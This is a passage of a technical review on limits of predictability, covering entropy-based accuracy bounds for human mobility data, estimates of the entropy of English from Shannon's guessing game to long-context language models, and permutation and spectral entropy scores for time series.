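They then removed the effect of staying put by keeping only stops of about 15 minutes or more, grouping nearby stops into places, and recording each stay as one symbol, however long it lasted. The upper limit on accuracy in predicting the next place was 71.1%. A first-order Markov chain, which guesses the place that has most often followed the current one, was right 39.8% of the time.

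An invented example shows how much the predictability of where a person will be in an hour can differ from the predictability of where they will move next. Suppose that each hour a person stays put with probability 88%, and otherwise moves to one of ten other places, chosen with equal probability. The best hourly forecast is right 88% of the time, which is exactly the limit calculated from the entropy rate of 0.928 bits. But the best forecast of the next place they move to is right only 10% of the time. If we check the person's location every quarter of an hour instead, the chance that they stay put between checks rises to about 97%, and so does the limit, although their destinations are no easier to guess.

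Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, reached similar results with 454 students from the same project. For predicting which 50-meter square a student would be in at the next quarter-hour step, the limit on accuracy was about 95%, and a Markov chain was right about 70% of the time. Its accuracy for each student was almost the same as always guessing "no move" (correlation 0.993). For predicting the next place a student would go, the limit was 68%, and the Markov chain was right about 40% of the time.

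They also found that the next place is hard to guess partly because, on average, 20–25% of moves were to a place the student had not visited before in the record and about 70% of all places appeared only once. A forecaster who chooses only from a student's earlier places therefore can't be right on more than 75–80% of moves.

The distance people travel is almost unrelated to how predictable their next place is. In Ikanovic and Mollgaard's data, the correlation between the two was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The limit on predictability was lower for students who divided their time among more places (correlation −0.26) and slightly lower for extroverts (−0.13).

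### The effect of resolution

A person is more likely to be in the same square at the next step when the map squares are larger or the time steps are shorter. In Ikanovic and Mollgaard's data, with 400-meter squares, the "no move" guess was right 70% of the time for the longest steps (four hours) and 91% for the shortest (15 minutes).

In *The impact of human mobility data scales and processing on movement predictability* (2021), Smolak, Siła-Nowicka and colleagues tested a much wider range of scales on about four weeks of precise location data from 500 Londoners. As the map squares grew, the median limit for predicting where a person would be at the next time step rose from 87.6% to 99.8%. The limit for predicting the next place they would go rose from 36.3% to more than 70% with squares of about a kilometer. Lengthening the time step lowered the limit at first, but with steps of many days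 it rose to 99.9%, because only the person's most visited place was left in the sequence.

Some of the results at coarse scales are probably errors. In Smolak and colleagues' next-place sequences, the same place never appears twice in a row, so a person with only two places must alternate between them, and the next place is certain. Smolak and colleagues instead write that it is 50% predictable because either place is equally likely. Match-length estimators overestimate the entropy of short alternating sequences, as in the ABABABAB example, and this may explain why the limit dipped for some of the coarsest maps.

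Because of these effects, researchers can't directly compare limits from studies with different scales. *A Theoretical Basis for Entropy-Scaling Effects in Human Mobility Patterns* (Osgood, Paul and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about the entropy rate, which changes with the scale even when the path is the same. How locations are recorded also matters. In data from Gowalla, where users chose when to report their location, *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) found that the limit peaked at about 40%. Twenty-three users never returned to any place.

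### Forecasters that beat the limit

*Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility* (Lu, Wetter and colleagues, 2013) tested whether real forecasting models could come close to the limit. The study used phone records of 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire and calculated a limit of 88%. Markov chains were right 87% of the time for trajectories the study classed as stationary and 95% for the others. According to the 2025 review, always guessing a person's most frequent place was right about 80% of the time. Taking the previous place into account raised this to above 90%, and considering earlier places as well added little.

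The task was easier than the hourly one. According to Cuttone and colleagues, the models had to predict only the last location of each day, and only by prefecture, so they mostly had to know where people slept. (Smolak and colleagues describe the areas as much smaller, a few square kilometers on average.)

The 95% is above the calculated limit of 88%. Non-stationary trajectories were easier to predict, which is possible because a person's statistics can change without making the next day hard to guess. Suppose someone spends 75 days in one town and the next 75 in another. Guessing "same as yesterday" is right on 148 of the 149 days after the first, or 99.3%. But the usual match-length formula gives an entropy rate of 0.366 bits for this record, which converts to a limit of only 93%.

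*Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (Han, Sun and Zheng, 2018) found a clearer failure in more than 70 million taxi trips in Shanghai. The paper represents each trip as a sequence of road segments, about 35 on average. In an earlier study, a neural network had predicted the next segment correctly 87.8% of the time on the same data.

A standard Lempel-Ziv compressor needed 15.94 bits per segment, almost as many as the 16 bits needed to number the city's 60,200 segments. Han and colleagues then replaced each segment's number with a label for the choice the driver made at the junction. The first segment and these labels are enough to recover the whole route, so hardly any information is lost. Yet the code length fell to between 1.12 and 1.15 bits, which gave limits of about 82%. Joining trips of equal length into longer sequences raised the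 limit to 85.3%, still below the network's accuracy.

The large drop in code length shows that the first estimate mainly measured the compressor's failure to find repeats among so many symbols. Han and colleagues call their result a counterexample to the 2010 study. Their result shows that an estimator that converges slowly can give a false limit, but they used a different compressor on much shorter sequences, so it doesn't show that the 93% figure is wrong.

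*Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019) compared the accuracy of seven kinds of predictor with the calculated limits of predictability for three datasets. PrivaMov covers 100 people in Lyon over 15 months, NMDC covers 191 people near Lake Geneva over 24 months, and GeoLife covers 182 people in Beijing over 36 months. The task was to predict the next place, without repeats. The most accurate predictor on all three datasets was a recurrent highway network, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps.

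| Dataset | Estimated entropy rate (bits) | Accuracy limit | Markov chain, last two places | Hidden Markov model | Recurrent highway network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivaMov | 6.63 | 50% | 47% | 60% | 76% |
| NMDC | 5.08 | 65% | 70% | 66% | 78% |
| GeoLife | 7.77 | 43% | 40% | 43% | 70% |

The network beat the limit by 13 to 27 percentage points. Kulkarni and colleagues also list Ikanovic and Mollgaard's Markov chain as 75.8% accurate, which would put it above its limit of 71.1%. But Ikanovic and Mollgaard reported 39.8% in their 2016 paper, close to the 40% that Cuttone and colleagues found with students from the same project.

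### How the theorem can hold when its limit fails

Fano's inequality requires the true entropy rate, but researchers have only an estimate. If the estimate is too high, the calculated limit on accuracy is too low, and a good forecaster can beat it without violating the inequality.

A successful forecaster can even show how large the error was. If 76% of guesses are right among PrivaMov's 2,651 places, Fano's inequality allows an entropy rate of at most

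H(0.24) + 0.24 × log₂ 2,650 = 0.80 + 2.73 = 3.5 bits

This is about half of the estimated 6.63 bits. The same calculation gives at most 3.2 bits for NMDC and 4.5 for GeoLife. It assumes that the test accuracy is typical and that the network used only each person's past.

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the overestimates to long memory. They found that the mutual information between two entries in a sequence falls roughly as a power law as the gap between them grows, more slowly than the exponential decay normally seen in a Markov chain. They argue that Lempel-Ziv estimators miss these long-range connections, which neural networks can learn, and that the whole method wrongly assumes that movement is Markovian.

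Part of this explanation is plausible, because match-length estimates converge slowly and long memory can make that worse. But Fano's inequality doesn't assume a Markov chain, and beating these limits doesn't require long memory, since a chain that used only the last two places did so on NMDC. Kulkarni and colleagues also say that the usual estimator cuts the record into separate phrases and ignores the connections inside them, but the formula they print uses the longest earlier match at every position.

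Another problem with the comparison is that Kulkarni and colleagues calculated one limit for each whole dataset but averaged the accuracy over individuals, which gives people with short records more weight than the limit does. Suppose one person supplies 90% of a dataset and is predictable 40% of the time, while nine others share the rest and are predictable 80% of the time. The best accuracy over the whole dataset is 44%, but the average over the ten people is 76%. A correct limit for the dataset could therefore be far below the average accuracy. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell how much of the gap this explains.

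A forecaster can also beat a correct limit by using information beyond the person's past movements, such as the weather, the person's calendar or where their friends are.

### More recent estimates

Limits on predictability can be lowered without new data. Smith and colleagues had already done this by counting only the places that can be reached in one step. Yu, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *An Information Theory Based Method for Quantifying the Predictability of Human Mobility*, estimated how likely people are to explore new places and included this in the calculation. This gave lower limits than earlier methods on simulated data and three real datasets. Adding outside factors such as weather and temperature raised predictability slightly.

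Lowering the upper limit on predictability is an improvement only if the limit is still valid. If the entropy estimate is already too high, refining the conversion from entropy to predictability makes the limit even easier for a forecasting model to exceed.

Xu and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison with real predictors, using GPS tracks from GeoLife and the taxi dataset T-Drive, and check-ins from two cities. By the study's own measure, several estimates based on the Bayes error rate had lower error than existing methods. On all four datasets, the Bayes-error estimates stayed close to the best accuracy of a varied set of predictors, even when a different predictor was the most accurate.

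That closeness is weaker evidence than it seems, because Xu and colleagues judged the estimates against a reference range that depends partly on the models' own accuracy. An estimate scores well if it is close to the accuracy of current models, so if all the models missed the same pattern, this test might not reveal it.

### What the 93% means

The 93% is an estimated upper limit on how often someone could predict the right tower area for the next hour, given only a typical user's past locations. The 2010 study made no such predictions, so nobody had reached 93% accuracy on its data. Even if the estimated entropy rate is correct, the best possible accuracy could be below 93%, because converting an entropy rate to an accuracy gives only an upper limit.

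Someone who tosses a fair coin every evening to choose between two cafés has a limit of 50%, although every choice is random. So a limit of 93% doesn't mean that the other 7% of behavior is random. The 2010 study encourages that reading by describing a person with a limit of 20% as appearing to choose locations at random at least 80% of the time.

The missing hours make the estimate less certain. Ikanovic and Mollgaard found their version of the extrapolation reliable only up to 50% missing data, well below the typical 70% in the phone records. Smolak and colleagues tested the original method by deleting up to 60% of complete records. With hourly steps, its entropy estimates were off by 25% on average. For a user with 64 places and an entropy of 0.8 bits, a 25% error in either direction would put the limit anywhere from 91% to 95%. If the study also mixed logarithm bases, which its text leaves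 unclear, correcting this would lower the limit for the same user to 89%.

These errors are small because the entropy is small, and it's small mainly because people seldom move from one hour to the next. The result may also not extend to other groups. *Multiscale entropy rate analysis of complex mobile agents* points out that the 2010 sample was mostly city dwellers who used their phones regularly. The 2010 study excluded people who seldom made calls, so it can't show whether their movements are equally regular.

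## How predictable is English text?

Estimates of the uncertainty about the next character of English text have fallen from about 4 bits to 1 bit or less as researchers have used better predictors and given them more of the preceding text. In the measurements with the longest context, on web pages, the uncertainty is still falling after about 10,000 characters. Nobody has established whether it levels off above zero.

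### Shannon's guessing game

If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the uncertainty would be log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits per character. In Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), letter frequencies reduce this to 4.03 bits, and the frequencies of pairs and triples reduce it to 3.32 and 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer blocks, and as blocks get longer, their counts soon become too small to give reliable frequencies. In *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026), Scharringhausen used contexts of up to six characters and extrapolated from there. This gave an implausibly low 0.716 bits per word for written American English and two negative results for text written by language models.

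Shannon instead used a person as the predictor, since anyone who speaks English knows a lot about its statistics. The person read the text so far and guessed the next character until they got it right, and the experimenter recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, the person needed one guess for 79 characters and two guesses for 8.

These numbers contain all the information in the text, because an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order could recover the text from them. So the uncertainty about the next character can't exceed the entropy of the numbers. If qᵢ is the share of characters that took i guesses, then

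Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ uncertainty ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

To see where the lower bound comes from, suppose an ideal guesser needs one guess 80% of the time and two guesses 20% of the time. If the chances are 80% and 20% before every character, the uncertainty is 0.722 bits per character, which is the upper bound. But the guesser would get the same results if the next character were certain 60% of the time and a toss-up between two characters the other 40%. The uncertainty would then average 0.4 bits per character, which is the lower bound.

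Shannon took 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and ran a similar test with 100 letters of context. These are some of the bounds, in bits per character:

| Letters known | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 13 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

More context can't raise the true values, but both bounds rise between 13 and 14 letters, so the sampling error must be large. With only 100 guesses, chance alone could easily move the last upper bound by 0.2 bits. Shannon also proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, and a person who guesses badly makes it too high. He argued from rough calculations that this error is smaller than the gap between an ideal guesser's lower bound and the true entropy.

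The number of guesses doesn't show how confident the guesser was, which is why the bounds are so far apart. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney tested where the true value falls between them with a program that gives a probability to every letter. On *Alice in Wonderland*, with five letters of context, the program's log loss was 1.97 bits, and the bounds calculated from its rankings were 1.30 and 2.32. If the uncertainty of Shannon's guesser fell at the same relative position between its bounds, it would be about 1.1 bits at 100 letters.

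Shannon's guesser, given the previous 100 letters, got the next one right on the first try 80% of the time. Shannon's lower bound on the entropy rate, 0.6 bits per letter, converts to an accuracy limit of 94%. His upper bound, 1.3 bits, converts to 85%, but a better guesser might beat that because the true entropy rate may be lower.

### Betting on the next letter

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next character instead of guessing it. Suppose a bettor divides all of their money among the 27 characters and receives 27 times the amount placed on the one that comes. After n characters, each dollar has become S = 27ⁿ × Q dollars, where Q is the product of the shares placed on the right characters. These shares act as probabilities, so the average log loss is

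−(1/n) log₂ Q = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S

A loss of 1.3 bits over 75 characters would turn one dollar into about 10⁷⁸.

*The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles* (Kontoyiannis, 1996) reports that individual bettors scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character, and that combining their bets gave between 1.25 and 1.35. Kontoyiannis considered these the most reliable estimates at the time. But they come from 75 characters of one sentence in the same biography, and sentences vary a lot in how predictable they are. When Kontoyiannis applied a match-length estimator to five 75-character passages of Jane Austen, the results ranged from 1.25 to 1.84 bits per character.

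Whole books also differ in predictability. The same estimator gave 0.92 bits for the King James Bible, 1.77 for four Austen novels and 2.15 for two by James Joyce. Match-length estimates can be far off, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference. English therefore has no single entropy rate, and each figure here applies only to the kind of text it was measured on.

Computers did worse than the bettors for years. In 1992 a model that predicted each word from the previous two, trained on more than 500 million words, needed 1.75 bits per character. By 1996 the best compressors needed about 1.46. Kontoyiannis attributed the gap to these models' short contexts and to people's understanding of what they read.

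### Hilberg's conjecture

Shannon's results seemed to level off at around 100 letters. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg replotted them on log-log axes and saw a pattern in which uncertainty keeps falling, roughly as one over the square root of the context length. The total entropy of a text would then grow only as the square root of its length, and the entropy rate would be zero. As *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) explains, a zero rate would mean that the infinite past of a text determines its next character.

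Shannon's data stop at 100 letters and are too few and too noisy to show that the entropy rate is zero. In a weaker version of the conjecture, the rate need not be zero, but the information shared by two neighboring stretches of text still grows as a power of their length. Longer contexts then keep improving predictions, but the uncertainty can approach a positive value.

Researchers can now test Hilberg's original rule. If the uncertainty is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits at 100 letters, the rule implies it should fall to between 0.06 and 0.13 bits at 10,000 letters.

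### Language models with long contexts

A large language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so researchers can calculate its log loss directly. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek did this in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2026) for four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using nine collections of text that included web pages, Wikipedia, news and poetry. They converted tokens to characters using the average token length.

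On web pages, the loss at 100 characters was within Shannon's bounds. It then kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, without leveling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the models agreed almost perfectly. The loss of the fourth, which Scheibner and colleagues had trained themselves on at least 100 times less data, fell similarly but slightly more slowly. The loss fell much more slowly than Hilberg's rule predicts, although Scheibner and colleagues note that it could still approach zero.

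About half of the decline came from a growing share of tokens that the model could predict with near certainty. The other half came from a gradual drop in uncertainty about the rest.

Poetry was harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and the loss on it seemed to reach a real plateau. The poetry test used at most 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters, so it can't show what happens in longer texts.

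Each web-page sample began within 100 characters of the start of a page, so a longer context also meant a later position on the page. If the later parts of long pages are more repetitive, for example because they contain lists or comments, some of the decline could come from the position and not from the extra context.

Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without a language model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurred at a given distance and calculated the mutual information between them. With about a billion pairs, the error from undersampling was far below 0.0001 bits. In web text, the mutual information fell by only about a quarter for each tenfold increase in distance, and it was still measurable at thousands of characters. In Wikipedia, it was smaller and seemed to fall faster beyond 1,000 characters. Over that range, the models' loss also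 declined more slowly on Wikipedia than on web pages.

This confirms that distant characters are related, but not that the entropy rate is zero. Suppose again that someone draws one of two coins from a pocket and tosses it forever. Any two tosses share 0.025 bits of information, however far apart they are, because both depend on which coin was drawn. Yet once enough tosses have revealed the coin, further tosses don't help predict the next one, and the uncertainty stays well above zero. Pages could be similar, with a topic and a style that the reader gradually works out. Scheibner and colleagues consider this explanation and calculate that, since web text shows no plateau, the uncertainty that remains once the topic and style are known would have to be less than half a bit per character.

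*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) fits such a model to the same curves. Each document in the model has its own version of the grammar. The uncertainty is a constant floor plus a term for what the reader still has to learn about that grammar, and this term shrinks as new rules become rarer. Because the model assumes a floor, the fit shows only that a slow decline is compatible with one, not that one exists.

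### An entropy rate from the structure of stories

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, treated the entropy rate as a fixed number and tried to explain its value. They ran a 70-billion-parameter language model on 925 Reddit stories, plotted each story's total log loss against its length, and fitted a straight line. The slope was 2.56 nats, or 3.69 bits, per token. At three to four characters per token, this is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character. The lower end is more likely, since Scheibner and colleagues counted about four characters per token in narrative text.

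To explain this figure, they divided each text into at most K chunks, divided each chunk again in the same way, and continued down to single tokens or chunks that would not split. Their theory assumes that the divisions fall at random. A chunk of n tokens then has

Z = (n + K − 1)! / [n! (K − 1)!]

equally likely arrangements, because K − 1 dividers can go anywhere among the tokens. The entropy of the whole tree is ln Z for the first division plus the average entropy of the resulting chunks. In long texts it grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

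A language model then divided real stories into coherent chunks. The chunk sizes matched the theory best with K = 4, for which the theory gives about 2.5 nats per token, close to the measured 2.56. The best K was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for those written by people and 6 for modern poetry, and the measured entropy rose in the same order.

The striking match is weak evidence that a story's structure explains its entropy. The tree records where the divisions fall, not which words appear. If it accounted for nearly all of the entropy, someone who knew only the divisions could work out almost every word. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out word choice and grammar, and present structure as accounting for a major part of the entropy but not all.

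The 2.5 nats also include differences that don't exist in the text. With K = 4, a chunk of two tokens has ten arrangements because the theory counts the positions of empty chunks, but a reader could see only two outcomes, split or not split. If we count only visible divisions, the entropy of trees of this kind is at most about 1.9 nats per token, whatever their probabilities. So the close match with 2.56 depends partly on how the theory counts empty chunks.

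Poetry was harder to predict than the other texts tested in both studies, but their findings differ on whether there is a stable rate. Zhong and colleagues' straight line implies the same average uncertainty per token throughout a story, while Scheibner and colleagues found that uncertainty keeps falling in most kinds of text. The straight line doesn't rule out such a fall. If the total loss grew as the length to the power 0.9, the entropy rate would be zero. Yet for stories of 100 to 2,500 tokens, about the range in the Reddit sample, the curve would depart from a straight line by no more than 3% of its final height, even as the uncertainty per token fell by more than a quarter.

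### Is the entropy rate of English above zero?

All of these log losses, like code lengths in general, are upper bounds on the uncertainty, provided the model wasn't trained on the text. This is hard to guarantee because language models are trained on much of the public web. A model that has memorized a page can have a loss far below a new reader's uncertainty. Memorization could even produce a falling curve, because a longer context makes a memorized page easier to recognize.

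Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model on a filtered part of the web collection they also used for testing. They say it's unclear whether the differences between kinds of text come from the texts themselves or from the models' training data. Their news articles are dated, so researchers can test a model on articles published after its training ended.

Even with entirely new text, these measurements couldn't show whether the entropy rate is zero. A falling curve may level off beyond the longest context tested, and a plateau may occur only because the model can't use more context. An upper bound of 1 bit per character is compatible with any lower rate, including zero, although *Regular Hilberg Processes* described the evidence for a positive rate of about 1 bit per character as overwhelming.

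The evidence for a zero entropy rate is no better. Dębowski (2023), in *Multiperiodic Processes*, finds a weakness in each of the main arguments. Hilberg relied only on data from Shannon's guessing experiments. A later study extrapolated a curve fitted to language models' losses, but such fits can be numerically unstable. A third argument relied on how quickly the longest repeated passage grows with the length of a text, but that growth implies a zero rate only for a different measure of entropy.

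Dębowski also shows that a source can have some of the statistics of language and still have an entropy rate of zero. The example combines infinitely many repeating cycles, and chance determines only where each cycle starts. New symbols keep appearing, as new words do in a long text, and each one reveals where another cycle starts. New symbols become rarer over time, so the average uncertainty per symbol shrinks toward zero. Dębowski doesn't consider this a realistic model of English because its cycles are too rigid.

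## Does the approach work for measured quantities, and does it track real forecast errors?

An analyst has to convert measured quantities such as temperatures, prices and animal populations into symbols before estimating an entropy rate, and the choice of conversion changes the estimate. Many researchers therefore use simpler scores, based on the order of neighboring values or the strength of cycles. Series that score as more predictable tend to have smaller forecast errors, but the relationship is sometimes very weak, and none of the scores sets a limit on forecast accuracy.

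### Cutting a series into bins

Suppose each value in a series is 0.8 times the previous value plus Gaussian noise. An analyst divides the range into equally likely bins, and a forecaster must predict the next bin from the latest one alone.

| Number of bins | Entropy of a bin (bits) | Uncertainty given the latest bin (bits) | Forecastability from the latest bin (bits) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
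| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 80% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.49 | 0.51 | 54% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.36 | 0.64 | 33% |
| No cutting | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.74 | 0% |

The entropy and the remaining uncertainty both rise without limit as the bins get finer. For narrow bins of equal width, the classical formula that Magland reviews adds one bit to the entropy rate each time the width is halved. Coarse bins discard information. With two bins, knowing the latest value's bin gives the forecaster barely a third of the 0.74 bits that the exact value would provide. The bins of earlier values can recover some of the loss, but by Catt's result on summaries of the past, they can't raise the total above 0.74 bits.

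In the last two columns, going from two bins to eight more than doubles the forecastability but cuts the best accuracy from 80% to 33%. Calling a temperature series "80% predictable" therefore means little without specifying the bins. Forecastability is the safer measure because it settles at a finite value as the bins get finer. But estimating it with fine bins takes a long record, since even eight bins allow 512 different blocks of three.

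Smoothing the data first also changes the result. If a filter completely removes half of the frequencies from a Gaussian series, then once the bins are small, halving their width adds only about half a bit to the entropy rate. Before rounding, such a series is perfectly predictable from its infinite past, even if the original was pure noise.

Chaotic systems without noise are an exception, because their entropy rate stays bounded however fine the bins. For example, if each value in a series is 4x(1 − x), where x is the previous value and lies between 0 and 1, the entropy rate never exceeds 1 bit per step. The highest rate that any choice of bins can produce is called the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy. Darmon (2018), in *Specific Differential Entropy Rate Estimation for Continuous-Valued Time Series*, points out that this quantity is infinite for any system with random noise in its dynamics, and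 that applied papers largely ignore this difference.

Darmon avoids bins by estimating the probability density of the next value given the last few. The entropy of a density can be negative, and it depends on the units, so recording a temperature in tenths of a degree instead of degrees adds 3.32 bits. Darmon's method chooses how many past values to use by checking how well the estimated densities predict observations that were left out, so in effect it fits a flexible forecasting model.

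### Using the order of values

Permutation entropy, which Christoph Bandt and Bernd Pompe introduced in 2002, needs no bins. It looks at short windows of m successive values and keeps only their order. For each window, the analyst lists the positions from the lowest value to the highest. The window 9, 11, 6 becomes 3-1-2, because the third value is the lowest, then the first, then the second. There are m! possible orders. If p(π) is the share of windows with order π, then

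H(m) = −Σ p(π) log₂ p(π)

Researchers usually divide this by its maximum, log₂(m!), to get a score between 0 and 1.

Pennekamp, Iles and colleagues (2019), in *The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series*, work through the series 6, 9, 11, 6, 8, 13, 5, 3 with m = 3:

| Window | Order | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 9, 11 | 1-2-3 | 4.2 |
| 9, 11, 6 | 3-1-2 | 4.2 |
| 11, 6, 8 | 2-3-1 | 4.2 |
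| 6, 8, 13 | 1-2-3 | 8.7 |
| 8, 13, 5 | 3-1-2 | 10.9 |
| 13, 5, 3 | 3-2-1 | 18.7 |

Two orders occur twice and two occur once, so the shares are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The entropy is 1.92 bits, and dividing by log₂ 6 = 2.585 gives a score of 0.74. This score is not evidence of structure, because six independent draws from six equally likely orders would average about 0.72.

The weighted version counts each window in proportion to its variance. The steep fall at the end of the example then makes up 37% of the total instead of 17%, and the score becomes 0.72. The weighting matters most when small noise is added to large movements. If a signal jumps between two levels and jitters slightly around each, most windows contain only jitter. The ordinary score is then close to 1, while the weighted score mostly reflects the jumps.

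Even the weighted score can make a regular series look like noise. Suppose a population alternates between a high and a low value with slight noise, and the analyst builds windows from every second value. Each window then contains only high values or only low ones, so the noise determines their order. Pennekamp and colleagues found that this gives a score near 1.

They also warn against processing the data first. In one example, a steadily rising series has a score of 0, and removing its trend raises the score to 0.6. Smoothing lowers the score because it creates more windows that only rise or only fall.

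### Is permutation entropy an entropy rate?

José Amigó, Matthew Kennel and Ljupco Kocarev proved in 2005 that, as the windows grow without end, the permutation entropy per value tends to the entropy rate of an ergodic source, or to the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy of an ergodic dynamical system. The second result is little help with noisy measurements, because the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy is then infinite.

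The score researchers use is a rule of thumb. They normally choose windows of three to six values and divide the entropy H(m) by log₂(m!), a step that isn't in the theorem. In a system with a finite entropy rate, H(m) grows roughly in proportion to the window length m, but log₂(m!) grows faster, so the score drifts toward zero as the windows lengthen. For independent noise, it stays at 1. The score therefore depends on the window length as well as the system, and subtracting it from 1 doesn't give the forecastability in bits.

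The score can be misleading for a chaotic sequence, such as one generated by the rule 4x(1 − x). For windows of three, the orders 1-2-3, 3-1-2, 2-3-1, 2-1-3 and 1-3-2 have long-run shares of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and 3-2-1 never occurs. The entropy is 2.15 bits and the score is 0.83, so the sequence looks close to random, even though anyone who knows the rule and the current value can calculate the next one exactly.

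### Spectral entropy

Another score that needs no forecast comes from a series' spectrum, which shows how its variance divides among slow and fast cycles. Georg Goerg used it in 2013 in forecastable component analysis, which searches for the weighted combination of several series that looks easiest to forecast. The score treats the spectrum as a probability distribution over frequencies and equals 1 minus the ratio of that distribution's entropy to the maximum possible entropy. A pure cycle has all of its variance at one frequency and scores 1, while white noise has a flat spectrum and scores 0.

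Despite its name, spectral entropy measures how variance is spread over frequencies and does not directly measure uncertainty about the next value. Morawski (2025) objects that the method detects only cyclic patterns and misses trends and more complex behavior. This is too strong for trends, because slow drift concentrates variance at low frequencies, which raises the score. But the method does miss any structure that leaves the spectrum flat. For example, the series generated by iterating 4x(1 − x) has no correlation between values at different times, so it scores 0, the same as white noise.

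Morawski proposes measuring the mutual information between a stretch of the past and a stretch of the future. If the future stretch is long enough, adding one more past value increases this information by the amount of uncertainty about the next value that a forecaster could still remove by looking further back. This is close to the theory of the entropy rate, but it requires estimating the probabilities of long stretches, which is the original difficulty.

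### The computer-performance test

*Model-free quantification of time-series predictability* (Garland, James and Bradley, 2014) compared weighted permutation entropy with real forecast errors on 120 series. Each series records how many instructions a processor completed per clock cycle. The researchers ran three programs 15 times each and split each run of one program into six segments, which gave eight processes with 15 series each.

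Four methods forecast the last 10% of each series one step at a time. The first repeated the previous value, and the second used the mean of all earlier values. The third was ARIMA, a standard linear model. The fourth, a nearest-neighbor method, found the earlier stretch most similar to the latest values and predicted what had followed it. An error of 1 in the table equals the average error from repeating the previous value across the first 90% of the series.

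| Process | Weighted permutation entropy | Last value | Mean | ARIMA | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matrix loop | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Linear algebra, segment 5 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 20.87 | 2.37 | 0.72 |
| Linear algebra, segment 3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 31.39 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Linear algebra, segment 6 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 2.20 | 1.44 | 0.74 |
| Linear algebra, segment 4 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 2.66 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
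| Linear algebra, segment 2 | 0.85 | 1.13 | 3.05 | 2.16 | 1.28 |
| Compiler | 0.94 | 1.14 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Linear algebra, segment 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 2.68 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The matrix loop's low entropy suggested that the series contained more structure than ARIMA had captured, even though ARIMA's error of 0.60 might have looked respectable on its own. The nearest-neighbor method reduced the error to 0.05.

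Across the processes, the 120 series provide only eight distinct cases, because repeated runs of the same program had nearly the same entropy. The rank correlation between the entropy and the lowest average error in each row is 0.60, below the roughly 0.74 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with eight cases. The main exception to the trend is segment 1, which has the highest entropy but one of the lowest errors. Garland and colleagues explain that its frequent one-point dips make repeating the last value a poor forecasting method, which shrinks every error measured relative to that method.

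Garland and colleagues also fitted a curve to the entropy and the best error for each series, and they suggest trying another method when an error is well above the curve. This is sensible, but an error on the curve only means that a method did about as well as the best of these four methods. They acknowledge that the curve isn't a formal result and that other methods might do better.

### Ecology and disease

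Pennekamp and colleagues ran a broader test with 461 series of animal and plankton populations from the field and the laboratory. They fitted a family of nonlinear models to the first two thirds of each series and measured the forecast error on the last third as a share of the range of values. Series with higher entropy tended to have larger errors. Entropy alone explained 21% of the variation in error (confidence interval 15% to 27%), and the length of the series explained 18%. Entropy, length and two measures of how complicated the dynamics were together explained 35%.

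This supports a real but moderate link across very different populations. But the series were short, with a median of 50 values. Garland and colleagues give 100 windows per possible order as an example of enough data, which would take about 600 values for windows of three. A typical ecological series had eight windows per order. Pennekamp and colleagues report that the results held for windows of up to five values. At five, however, a series of 50 values has only 46 windows for 120 possible orders, so its score can't exceed 0.80 even if it is pure noise. They also say there is no generally accepted way to calculate the uncertainty of a permutation entropy.

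Their simulations also show that the link depends on the kind of noise. They varied the growth rate of a simulated population to produce both regular cycles and chaos. The link remained when there were errors in measuring the population, but strong random disturbances to the population itself largely hid it.

In 2019, Samuel Scarpino and Giovanni Petri applied permutation entropy to records of nine infectious diseases. Measured predictability fell as the records got longer. According to Pennekamp and colleagues, Scarpino and Petri concluded that for most diseases the forecast horizon is often well beyond the length of an outbreak, so prediction is likely to succeed. Entropy alone isn't enough to support that conclusion. A longer record can be less predictable because the disease's behavior changes, but entropy estimates from short records are also too low, which makes those records look more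 predictable than they are. Even with a correct score for a single outbreak, we wouldn't know how large the forecast errors will be.

### A correlation that shrank

In the largest test, Catt (2026), *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, estimated how much information one value contains about the value a given number of steps later, using only data from before the forecasts. This score differs from an entropy rate because it uses one past value instead of the whole past. The estimate compares distances between neighboring data points, so the values don't have to be grouped into bins.

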